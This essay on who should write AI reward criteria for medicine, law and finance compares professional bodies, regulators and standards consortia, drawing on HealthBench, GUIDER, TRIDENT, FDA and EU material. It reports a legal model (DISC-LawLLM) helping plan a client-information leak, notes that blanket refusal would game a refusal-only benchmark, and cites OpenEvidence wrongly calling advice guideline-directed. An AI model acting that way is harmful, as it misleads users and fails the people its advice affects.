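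The *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline for the Assessment and Management of Low Back Pain and Sciatica* shows how much work goes into a guideline. The panel held seven online meetings between December 2022 and May 2023. Members read the evidence and filled in a survey before each meeting. They then settled their judgements by discussion, or by a 60 percent vote if discussion failed, and recorded the differing views. Independent experts reviewed the complete guideline before it went to a national scientific committee.

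Not every guideline is developed this carefully. The US Congress asked for a study of the problem in a 2008 Medicare law, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IOM Releases Standards for Developing Clinical Practice Guidelines*. The resulting report, the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), set eight standards. Guideline panels should work transparently, manage conflicts of interest (industry payments to authors are a long-standing worry), include people from several disciplines and from the affected groups, and rely on a systematic review. They should also rate the evidence and the strength of each recommendation, word recommendations clearly, get outside review, and update the guideline when the evidence changes.

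HealthBench is reasonably transparent, since OpenAI published its criteria. But its physicians wrote those criteria from their own judgement, without a systematic review for each one, and nobody graded how sure the physicians were.

### Anchoring the reward in guidelines

*Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Kenya published two months after HealthBench's release, argued that the benchmark's reliance on expert opinion risks building individual physicians' habits and regional biases into the models. It said the problem was worst for poorer countries, where local guidelines may differ from what the physicians assumed and tropical diseases that HealthBench barely covers are common.

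They propose tying rewards to version-controlled clinical guidelines, which are stored so that anyone can see which edition was in force and what changed. Each criterion in a rubric would link to the recommendation it came from. Criteria backed by better evidence would count for more, and an override would adjust the scoring where the patient's circumstances make the standard recommendation wrong. For instance, a response should not lose points for failing to order a scan at a clinic without a scanner. They would keep HealthBench's openness and its use of physicians, and eventually add feedback from patient outcomes.

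The link is the most immediately useful part. If the criterion about feverish infants linked to a numbered recommendation, a paediatrician could check it in a minute, and a developer would know which criteria to revisit when the recommendation changed. But this is only a proposal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the Kenyan group ran no evaluation and had no access to a model or computing power.

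Weighting by evidence is trickier. Suppose the rubric for the feverish baby halved the points for any criterion that rests on low-certainty evidence. Nobody will run a trial that leaves feverish newborns at home, so "sends the baby to urgent care" might well fall from 10 points to 5. Answer A, which recommends urgent care, would drop from 0.56 to 0.45, and Answer B, which offers tips on fluids and comfort, would rise from 0.63 to 0.77. Weighting by the strength of the recommendation avoids this. If urgent care counted double because the panel strongly recommended it, A would score 0.68 and B 0.46. Panels sometimes make strong recommendations on weak evidence, as *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* discusses, and a reward based only on the evidence grade would leave out their judgement in those cases.

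The grade may do more good if the model has to report it. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical research, gives an answer 2 points if its stated certainty is within one GRADE level of the published review's. Another criterion checks that the answer uses "probably" or "likely" for moderate certainty and "may" or "might" for low certainty. Training a model on criteria like these would reward it for expressing uncertainty when the evidence is poor. The rubrics are still one author's drafts, and physicians are reviewing them.

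Guidelines could also give developers a standard other than opinion for checking a judge model. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench only with physicians' verdicts, and Kaul and Khurshid (2026) point out in *Position* that about 91 percent of the physicians' verdicts came from examples that only two clinicians had marked. GPT-4.1 could therefore agree with doctors often and still be wrong. Guidelines alone would not resolve the complaint about regions, because a criterion can match an American guideline and still be wrong for Kisumu.

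A guideline-based reward has the same problem unless someone picks the right guideline. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes one way to find where guidelines differ. An AI model compares the US edition of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, with the international edition, and older editions with current ones, then writes test cases where they differ.

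### Guidelines as training rewards

The American College of Radiology has spent nearly thirty years rating which scans suit which patients. Its panels review the literature, rate the evidence using GRADE, and label each scan "usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" or "usually not appropriate". The criteria covered 257 topics by September 2025, but in a 2009 study fewer than 1 percent of clinicians used them as their main reference. A society in that position might see training rewards as a way to reach doctors who don't consult the criteria.

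Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, turned 30 of the topics into about 1,800 examples, each pairing a patient's situation and a scan with the ACR's label and reasons. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with several rewards. The simplest gave credit for the right label in the right format. Another also had a judge model compare the model's reasoning with the ACR's. A version that needed less computing measured how closely the model's sentences matched each of the ACR's reasons, averaged the scores, and gave credit only if the label was right.

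They reported macro F1, a score that weights the three labels equally, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common one. They also tested four conditions that had not appeared in training.

| Model | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, reward for label and format | 33.5% | 31.0% |
| Same reward, with summaries of the ACR's cited studies | 45.6% | 40.5% |
| Summaries, plus reward for matching ACR reasons | 51.6% | 44.5% |
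| Summaries, plus reward from a judge model | 52.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no special training | 47.0% | 51.7% |

Rewarding the ACR's reasoning helped, but the largest single gain, 12 points, came from letting the model read the studies. On new topics, a much larger model with no special training scored higher than the small models, although the small models did slightly better when common labels counted for more. This is mildly encouraging for a professional body, because its criteria can teach a small model the topics they cover, but it is less clear that they teach reasoning that carries over to other topics.

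Cancer guidelines are richer material, because many of them are decision trees. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) took 55 trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres, and used GPT-4o to list every route from the first branch to a final recommendation. People checked the routes. AI models then invented a patient for each route, and filtering left 7,747 multiple-choice questions about what to do next.

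Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, used these questions to train a model on the reasoning that leads to an answer as well as the answer itself. They ran into two difficulties. Doctors can reach the same correct decision by different routes, so a reward that accepts only one route penalizes good reasoning. A route can also follow the guideline but stop before it answers the question, for example at a test when the question was about treatment.

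Their method, GUIDER, has the model propose four possible routes for each patient and gives more weight to those that cover more of the guideline's steps. The model then answers the case, and the reward is

reward = correct × (1 + 0.2 × route score)

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the route score measures overlap with the weighted proposals. A model therefore earns nothing for following the guideline to a wrong answer. The results for Qwen3-14B, an open model, were as follows.

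| Training | Answer accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Correct answers only | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Answers and one reference route | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

The middle rows matter most to a professional body. The model trained on answers alone was usually right but often didn't follow the guideline's reasoning, while the model trained on a single official route followed it more closely but was wrong more often. A professional body that only handed over its flowcharts and asked for models to follow them could therefore make the product worse.

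GUIDER mostly avoided the trade-off, but it still scores its proposed routes against one annotated route. It measures overlap by shared words, so a clinically identical step that is worded differently can receive no credit. On RealMedQA, a set of realistic clinical questions scored out of 5, it reached 1.9, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6-Sol, a general OpenAI model. Bhatt and Zitnik also point out that their guidelines come mainly from high-income countries, the problem Mutisya and colleagues wanted guidelines to solve.

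Following guidelines doesn't always produce good care. Kaul and Khurshid describe a real patient, an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. She was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause swelling, and furosemide, which drains fluid and had lowered her potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and cut the furosemide, and she improved. OpenEvidence recommended more furosemide and described its answer as guideline-directed. Guidelines rarely cover cases where one drug causes a symptom that another drug is then prescribed to treat. A single published case, chosen to make a point, cannot show how often this happens, but it is a good example of what a contextual override would have to catch.

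Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train on patients' outcomes after treatment, and they consider guidelines too simplified and too slow to update to serve as ground truth. A professional society could accept most of that. Its panels already base recommendations on outcomes where trials have measured them, and someone still has to decide how much extra risk a given extra benefit justifies.

### Who did the converting

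Neither the ACR nor the NCCN ran these projects. Two University of Edinburgh researchers converted the imaging criteria, and university researchers converted the cancer trees. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also came from outside the two bodies, through a collaboration between Peking University People's Hospital and the technology company Ant Group. The team built an AI agent that imitates a guideline panel. The agent turns a question into PICO form, looks first in the NCCN lung cancer guideline and then in reviews and trials, grades what it finds, and extracts rubric items.

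The agent produced 1,691 items for 92 questions, and the team reports 90 percent agreement with clinicians. Positive items are tiered from "must have" to "nice to have", and negative items from irrelevance to catastrophic error. A single catastrophic error fails the whole answer. The team used the rubrics for testing, but a developer could also train on them in their current form. GPT-5 scored 0.72 on factual questions and 0.45 on questions where the evidence was thin or conflicting.

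Converting guidance involves choices that a society would probably want to make itself. Tziakouri and Menolascina left out cases where the ACR's panel had not reached consensus, and Li and colleagues dropped decision trees with loops or ambiguous endings. Both choices make sense for an experiment, but they remove cases where a doctor might most want help, and a model trained on the remainder could represent oncology as more clear-cut than it is. The NCCN keeps its guidelines behind a login, so a society that wants a say in the conversion has some leverage through licensing.

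### Codes of conduct in law and finance

Lawyers and financial advisers have no equivalent of GRADE. Their professional bodies write mainly about conduct, such as keeping clients' secrets, disclosing conflicts of interest and not misleading people. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from three such codes: the American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics, the American Bar Association's Model Rules and the CFA Institute's code for investment professionals.

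The researchers, at Cambridge and University College London, used AI models to write requests that would break a specific rule. One was for advice on leaking a client's information to the press without getting caught, and another was for advice on presenting only the profitable years in a performance report. Three experts in the relevant field reviewed every request, and the team kept only those that all three agreed broke the rule. That left 2,635 requests: 911 in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine. Two AI judges then scored answers from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance.

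Of the 19 models tested, general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused most reliably, and several models specialised in law or finance did worst. DISC-LawLLM, a legal model, suggested encrypted messaging for the leak. Its developers had evidently taught it to help clients without teaching it what a lawyer may not help with. This is a fair argument for giving the bar a say in the reward model.

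Used as a reward, though, TRIDENT would teach a model only to refuse. Every request in it should be refused, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Hui and colleagues therefore ran a separate check on harmless requests. The problem comes partly from the codes. The Model Rules forbid a lawyer to represent both sides of a lawsuit, but they don't provide a way to judge whether a particular settlement offer is any good. The requirement for unanimity also removed the disputed cases, on which practising lawyers spend much of their time.

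A bar association that wanted to reward good legal work would need other material, such as model answers from experienced practitioners. As mentioned earlier, rubric scores match true quality poorly on expert legal tasks, so the association should probably begin with narrow jobs like checking a filing against court rules.

### Professional bodies that build systems

The American Arbitration Association went further than writing criteria when it launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. The system drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it becomes an award. The association worked with McKinsey's AI division and drew on its own past construction cases. Those cases gave it reference answers from the start, which Gunjal and colleagues' experiment suggests are the most valuable ingredient.

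It is an unusual professional body, if it is one at all, because it runs a dispute service for fees and does not license or discipline a profession. It also chose a narrow kind of case in which it controls the procedure, the records and the people who sign the result. The bar has no such control over the legal questions people ask a chatbot.

The ACR offers a more modest precedent. For years it has licensed a digital version of its imaging criteria for the software that doctors use to order scans. A reward licence could work similarly, with the society supplying the content and a company the engineering. But ordering software shows the criteria to doctors, who can disagree with them, while a reward shapes the model's answers out of the doctor's sight.

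### Why finance fits least

The CFA Institute can revoke a member's charter for misconduct, but that person can usually keep working in finance because most jobs there don't require a charter. In the United States, people can be barred from the industry by the Securities and Exchange Commission, state regulators and FINRA, which oversees brokers under the Commission's supervision. If the investment profession wanted to own the reward model for finance, it would be claiming an authority over AI models that it does not have over the people who work in the industry.

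Finance also has less professional guidance to build into a reward model. No financial body publishes a graded review of how much a retired couple should hold in shares. Some of the answer depends on forecasts that competent advisers disagree about, and much of the rest depends on the couple. Binding rules on what an adviser may recommend, where they exist, come mostly from regulators. Many advisers also work for firms that sell the products, so a committee of them would have a financial interest in how a model describes fees.

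Accountancy is a partial exception. States license public accountants and can withdraw the licence, and detailed technical standards cover much of the work, so a reward model for preparing accounts could have a firmer basis than a code of ethics. For investment advice, the CFA Institute's code could supply little more than a list of prohibitions.

### Engineers and money

The practical objection is that medical societies and bar associations employ few people who can train a language model and have much smaller budgets than vendors. Three Stanford radiologists, David Larson, Daniel Rubin and Curtis Langlotz, offered a reply before chatbots were the main concern. HealthExec's *3 steps toward setting and sustaining standards for medical AI* reports that they wanted to separate the definition of a diagnostic task from the algorithm that performs it. Medical societies would write the definition,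 including the clinical background, assessment criteria, image-labelling instructions, and worked examples and counterexamples. Developers would have to build to that definition and update their systems when it changed.

The same division could apply to rewards, with the society writing criteria and reference answers and the vendor doing the training. The costs look manageable. Hui and colleagues spent a little over $18,000 on annotation, about $7 for each request they kept. A society with a university partner could also run a trial, since Bhatt and Zitnik trained GUIDER on a single graphics processor. The trial would at least expose criteria that a small model can satisfy with bad answers, before the society offered them to a vendor.

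Members' time is probably the tighter limit. A set the size of HealthBench would need roughly 92,000 rubric items at the GAPS rate of about 18 per question. A society could have a model draft them from its guidelines and then check a sample, concentrating on the dangerous errors, but it would then depend on the quality of the drafting model. Similarly, the Stanford radiologists accepted that developers may have to propose and publish a task definition themselves where no society has done so.

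## The case for regulators

Vendors can ignore a medical society's rubric if they find it inconvenient or would rather train on whatever keeps users happy. A public authority can make the same rubric a condition of selling the product, so that a careful vendor doesn't lose customers to a careless one. The authority is also accountable for its actions. In the United States, an agency must usually publish a draft of a binding rule, take comments and explain its decision. A company or patient group harmed by the rule can then ask a court to strike it down, and voters can remove the politicians who appointed the agency's head.

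Supporters of regulators also point to people whom neither the vendor nor the profession serves. A parent may want antibiotics for a child's earache and a doctor may be willing to prescribe them, but each prescription adds a little to drug resistance, which harms other patients. If a bar association wrote the reward for legal questions, it would decide how often a model tells people to hire a lawyer, and its members would earn the fees. A law can at least require a regulator to consider tenants who cannot afford a lawyer.

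### Four degrees of involvement

A regulator could involve itself in the reward to four different degrees. In the case of the feverish baby, they would look like this.

| Degree | What the regulator would do |
|---|---|
| Writing the reward | Set the criteria, weights and scoring formula, and require vendors to train on them |
| Writing the criteria | Require that answers send very young babies with a fever to urgent care, and leave the weights, formula and training to the vendor |
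| Approving what others wrote | Review a rubric from a vendor or paediatric society, and reject it if tips on fluids can outscore urgent care |
| Testing only the result | Put questions about feverish babies to the finished product, however the vendor trained it |

An agency that wrote the whole reward would have the most control, but it would need to run training experiments, because it can't tell from reading a rubric what a model will learn from it. Writing only the criteria is easier, though the vendor could still reverse the agency's priorities by how it weights them. Approving a vendor's reward leaves most of the work to the vendor, which will usually understand its rubric better than the official reviewing it. Testing the trained model requires the least access, and a vendor can't easily train for questions it has never seen. But a test covers only the questions in it, and a failure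 doesn't show which part of the reward caused it.

Banking offers the longest record of a regulator approving measures that companies wrote for themselves.

### When banks measured their own risk

A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses first. Shareholders often prefer to put in less capital because that raises their return, but depositors and taxpayers may bear the cost if the bank fails. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, therefore agrees on minimum capital standards that its members write into their own rules.

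In the first Basel accord, in 1988, regulators wrote the whole formula for measuring the risk of a bank's loans. A bank multiplied each loan by a fixed risk weight and held capital worth at least 8 percent of the total. Nearly every company loan had a weight of 100 percent, whether the borrower was a solid multinational or a struggling start-up. A bank could therefore earn more interest on the same capital by lending to weaker companies. The Basel Committee responded by letting banks use their own models, for trading risk from 1996 and for loans under the second accord, Basel II, in 2004.

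Under Basel II, a bank with its supervisor's approval estimated the probability that each borrower would default. In the advanced version, it also estimated how much the borrower would owe at default and what share of that the bank would lose. The Basel Committee's formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement. In a reward model's terms, the banks supplied the verdicts and the regulator controlled how they were aggregated.

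Banks could hold less capital if they estimated lower risk, and their estimates came out too low. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that German loans whose risk banks estimated with their own models defaulted more often than the models predicted. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos studied large American loans shared among several banks. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same loan, so differences between borrowers can't explain the gap.

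Some of the variation was probably honest, because large companies rarely default, so banks have little data on them and reasonable models can produce different estimates. When the Basel Committee had 32 banks assess the same hypothetical loans in 2013, the differences were large enough to move an outlier's capital ratio from 10 percent to about 8 or 12 percent. A supervisor looking at only one bank's model would have struggled to tell whether its estimates were cautious or optimistic.

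In 2017 the Committee added an output floor. Banks may still use approved models, but their total risk-weighted assets (loans and other holdings, weighted by risk) can't fall below 72.5 percent of the total given by the regulator's standard formula. If the standard formula gives a bank €1,000 million, its floor is €725 million.

| Bank's own figure | Figure that counts | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
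| €800m | €800m | €64m |
| €500m | €725m | €58m |
| €400m | €725m | €58m |

Without the floor, the bank in the middle row would need only €40 million of capital. The floor stops it from reducing its requirement by lowering its estimate from 500 to 400. But the bank must hold the extra capital even if its loans really are that safe. And because the floor applies to the bank's total, a cautious estimate for one portfolio can offset an understated one for another.

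A regulator could use this design for AI. If a vendor reported that its model gives dangerous advice in 1 answer per 1,000, but the regulator's own, cruder test found 20 per 1,000, a 72.5 percent floor would make the regulator assume at least 72.5 percent of its own figure, or 14.5 per 1,000, when deciding where the product may be sold. The vendor would gain nothing by grading itself more leniently.

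But this would limit only the use of the vendor's figures. A reward changes the model it scores, whereas a bank's risk estimate doesn't change the borrower's risk, so a bad reward does harm before anyone reports a number. Errors in a bank's estimates are also easier to detect, because a loan eventually defaults or gets repaid, while a badly drafted will may not cause trouble for thirty years.

### Model-risk guidance

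American bank supervisors also have expectations about how banks manage models of all kinds. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance built around "effective challenge". This meant that people who understood a model but had not built it should look for its faults, and should have enough standing to force changes. Banks were to check that the model's design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. This applied to models they bought as well, even when the seller kept the details secret.

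The same idea would suit reward models. A vendor could give the power to halt a training run to clinicians who did not write the rubric. A bank buying an AI model could ask the vendor who had challenged the reward model used to train it, though the vendor might not answer.

However, the agencies revised the guidance in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI outside its scope. It covers a bank's statistical model for approving mortgages but not the chatbot that explains the mortgage to a customer. The bank must still manage the chatbot's risks under its general duties, but the guidance gives supervisors no particular reason to ask about the reward used to train it.

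### A financial rulebook as a reward

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's regulator of financial firms' conduct, publishes its Handbook of rules and principles, so anyone can try to turn it into a reward. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) did this with 16 principles drawn from the Handbook, on matters such as suitability, conflicts of interest and when to refer a client to a specialist. Sarkar, who works at Skelf Research, labelled the test questions without help from a compliance professional.

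The AI agent in this setup searches the Handbook, cites provisions, and either answers a question or passes it to a qualified human. The reward is

R = a × (checkable score) + b × (principles score) − penalty

where a and b are weights and the penalty applies if the agent breaks a fixed rule. The checkable score is the average of four things: whether the cited provisions exist, whether the answer shares enough wording with them, whether it has the right format, and whether the agent escalated (passed the question on) when it should have. For the principles score, a judge takes a sample of the principles and decides whether the answer follows each one. "Yes" earns 1.0, "partial" 0.6 and "no" 0.3.

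Sarkar chose those numbers. The FCA requires firms to treat customers fairly, but it has not said that partly fair treatment should score 0.6. Sarkar also decided which questions need a human, using five templates that include requests for a guarantee and for help with tax structuring. An FCA official might well decide differently.

Sarkar also turned the principles into fixed rules that block answers without a citation and force the agent to escalate to a human. In a test of 12 questions with a very simple agent, these rules cut the number of unsafe outcomes from four to one. The share of questions needing a human that reached one rose from 0 to 67%.

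The trials with a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B, were less encouraging. Sarkar ran them twice on the same eight questions, two of which needed escalation, with nominally identical settings. Before any extra training, the model escalated both of those questions in the first run but only one in the second. Training it to give better answers then appeared to make escalation worse in the first run and better in the second. The fixed rules never took effect, because the model cited a provision every time it answered.

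Sarkar rightly concludes that trials this small cannot separate the effect of training from noise, so nobody yet knows whether FCA principles make a good reward. The project is more useful as a warning to regulators that outsiders can encode a public rulebook, and that firms may come to treat the result as the regulator's view. To prevent this, the FCA could publish its own encoding, or at least a set of worked examples.

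### The FDA and the finished device

In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already decides whether some AI products may go on sale. In August 2026 it asked for views on generative AI in medical devices. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not binding, and the agency left open whether it has the legal authority to carry out the ideas in it.

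The most detailed account is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions. The agency is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors are assessed. A device would first take a broad set of benchmark tests and then undergo a clinical check, which could range from a replay of old cases to a prospective trial. Makers of riskier devices would need more evidence. Risk depends on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, so advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit ranks high even though it is only information.

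Several of the ideas would fix problems with existing tests. A device could lose marks for sending everyone to the emergency department as well as for false reassurance, and for refusing too much as well as too little. A model that refused everything would therefore fail, whereas Hui and colleagues' requests alone could not catch it. Rubrics would have to be based on guidelines or validated by experts. The adjudicators applying them, including any AI models, would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model. An OpenAI model, for example, presumably could not grade a product built on another OpenAI model.

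Companies would also have to set their test methods and pass marks in advance. Innolitics reports that the agency is considering shared benchmarks, which would replace each company's own test set with a common one. This approach would mainly involve testing the result, with some approval of the test's criteria.

The FDA's proposed framework for generative AI devices does not cover the training reward. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as saying that it would evaluate "the final user-facing device" rather than the foundation model (the general model underneath) on its own. The closest the framework comes to covering training is a voluntary file in which a foundation model's developer could confidentially describe the model. Innolitics' list of suggested contents includes the architecture, the origins of the training data, known failures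 in healthcare and a commitment to give notice of updates, but not the reward criteria. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" even this much. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any use, and that the device's maker would still have to prove the device safe and effective.

Tests can still shape rewards indirectly, since a company that expects to lose marks for over-referral will probably train against it. But this works only for products that count as medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA did not say which generative AI functions do. That usually depends on the maker's intended use, which *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) explains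 is hard to determine for a general model. The parents of the feverish baby may well be asking a chatbot that no device regulator has assessed.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they disagreed. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers wanted technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That position is hard to reconcile with the idea that the professions should write the standard.

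The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation in devices. This too concerns the product, but the association's general principles for AI go a little further. In them, the AMA wants the law, where possible, to require disclosure of key information about how developers design and build health AI, including possible sources of inequity in how they define the problem. A reward is part of that design, so such a law could require vendors to reveal their criteria, though it would not give doctors or the FDA a say in writing them.

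### Skills, pay and speed

Bank supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks all year, so there is a precedent for giving officials the access they would need to write or approve rewards. Finding officials with the right skills would be harder. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* says that regulators need proficiency in evaluating AI and more flexible ways to keep up with it. The FDA had by then authorised almost 1,000 AI-enabled devices, but a tool that flags a suspicious scan can be checked against a right answer. Ong and colleagues note that language models have no standard evaluation metrics and that their long answers still need human evaluators, which makes monitoring expensive.

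The US government's general pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Some agencies can pay more for scarce specialists, but the leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. A regulator could hire contractors, though many of the people who know how to train reward models work for the vendors or hope to. The EU instead sets broad legal duties and leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies.

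Regulators are also slow. According to Covington, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. Covington expects that formal policy on generative AI could take several months to years. The Basel output floor, agreed in 2017, will not apply in full in the EU until 2030. By contrast, OpenAI released HealthBench and its successor within twelve months. A regulator that wrote the reward itself would update it at something like the pace of the FDA and Basel rules, unless the law let it skip the consultation that makes its rules legitimate.

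Regulators can sometimes decide individual cases more quickly than they can write general rules. The FDA was accepting companies' plans for future changes to AI devices as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised such plans and the agency published guidance on them. This favours having regulators approve and test reward models rather than write standards for them. Those standards also may not be stable, since a new government can replace the advisers behind them.

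### Whether government may dictate professional advice

U.S. regulators face a legal problem as well as a practical one. RAPS reports that some members of an FDA advisory panel questioned whether the agency should be involved with generative AI at all, because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes similar doubts among legal experts about devices that can do a doctor's work.

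Moving the job to the states, which license doctors, would not solve the constitutional problem. The First Amendment restricts government control of speech, and professional advice is mostly speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. It still allowed rules on professional conduct that affect speech only incidentally, such as requiring surgeons to get informed consent.

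*Chiles v. Salazar* concerned how far states may regulate what licensed professionals say to clients. Colorado barred licensed therapists from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law, and the lower courts upheld it as a regulation of treatment. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles, holding that the law, as applied to talk therapy, restricted speech based on viewpoint and that the lower courts should have applied much stricter scrutiny. Justice Kagan agreed but wrote separately that a law restricting the content of therapy without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question.

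The case concerned a human professional, and the Court did not decide whether an AI model's answers are protected speech or whose speech they would be. A vendor would probably argue that choosing what its model says is an editorial decision like a publisher's. A regulator would reply that it is setting safety requirements for a product. Neither argument is certain to win, but the four degrees of involvement carry different legal risks. An agency that wrote the reward would rank lawful answers and order a company to produce the ones it preferred. On a disputed subject such as gender medicine or abortion, that looks a lot like the viewpoint rule Colorado lost on. Testing whether a product gets drug doses right is much easier to defend, because the agency can point to a physical harm and doesn't need to take a side.

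Governments in some other countries have more legal freedom to set reward criteria. The UK has no equivalent of the First Amendment that would let a court strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament could authorise the FCA to write reward criteria for investment advice. A vendor selling the same model in London and New York might then have to train it on UK criteria that the US government could not lawfully impose.

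## The case for consortia and standards bodies

Supporters of consortia argue that no other candidate has all the expertise, money and trust needed to write a reward alone. Vendors have no mandate from the professions, while professional bodies and regulators are short of engineers. Supporters conclude that the parties should either write the reward together or split the job so that each does the part it is good at.

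A shared rubric would also save vendors money, because ten vendors that each hire their own physicians pay ten times for much the same criteria. Like a regulator's rule, it would protect careful vendors from careless rivals, as long as the rivals train on it. A private group's standard also avoids the First Amendment problem, at least until a government makes it compulsory.

### How a consensus standard is made

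Standards bodies have written shared technical rules for more than a century, and most follow a similar procedure. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that use it. Someone proposes a standard, and the organisation announces the project so that anyone with a direct interest can take part. It sorts committee members into interest groups, such as producers and users. ANSI usually considers a committee balanced if no group has a majority, or more than a third of the seats if the standard concerns safety. The committee publishes a draft, considers every comment, replies to objections in writing and votes. Approval requires consensus, which means more than a bare majority but not necessarily unanimity. Anyone who thinks the committee broke its own rules can appeal.

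A rubric for advice about feverish infants would be a safety matter, so vendors could hold at most a third of the committee's seats, with clinicians, hospitals and parents' groups sharing the rest. If a vendor objected that giving 10 points for advising urgent care would send too many babies to hospital, the committee would have to reply. The vendor could appeal if the committee ignored the objection, but it probably couldn't appeal on the ground that 10 was the wrong number.

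Private standards are voluntary, but companies come under pressure to comply when someone with power over them relies on one. Many US states and cities have adopted into law the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association publishes. A 1995 federal statute requires agencies to use private consensus standards instead of their own where practical. Courts may accept a standard as evidence of what a careful company would do, and a hospital can require compliance in a contract. The EU has built a system of product regulation on private standards and is now trying to extend it to AI.

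### Europe's standards for AI

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. The EU's AI Act takes the same approach to high-risk systems. These include software that scores people's credit, helps judges interpret the law or triages emergency patients, as well as AI in many medical devices. A chatbot that answers the public's legal questions would usually not count as high-risk.

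The European Commission asks for a standard, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write it through a joint committee called JTC 21. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings but don't draft or vote. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it can't rewrite the technical content.

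Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that do get a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to show that a system breaks the law. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show for itself that its system complies. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*.

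*Article 41* also lets the European Commission write "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, do too little about fundamental rights or deliver something other than what it asked for. It can do so only if it has cited no standard on the subject and expects to cite none within a reasonable period. If it later cites one, it must repeal the matching specifications. A company that doesn't follow the common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

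The standards bodies have missed their deadlines badly enough for the EU to change the law.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requested standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | It updated the request, with a new deadline of August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the work |
| July 2026 | They adopted the first standard, EN 18286, and the EU postponed the high-risk rules |
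| October 2026 | The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and gives late standards as one reason. The other standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service has kept up to date. The Commission could have threatened to write common specifications when the standards bodies missed their deadlines, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage and might issue guidance instead.

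Some of the delay came from the difficulty of the subject. Slides published by the Council of the European Union describe the standards as technically complex and the first of their kind, and many of the experts as new to drafting. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail and with how they fitted together. It also ruled out an existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, because its concept of risk differs fundamentally from the Act's.

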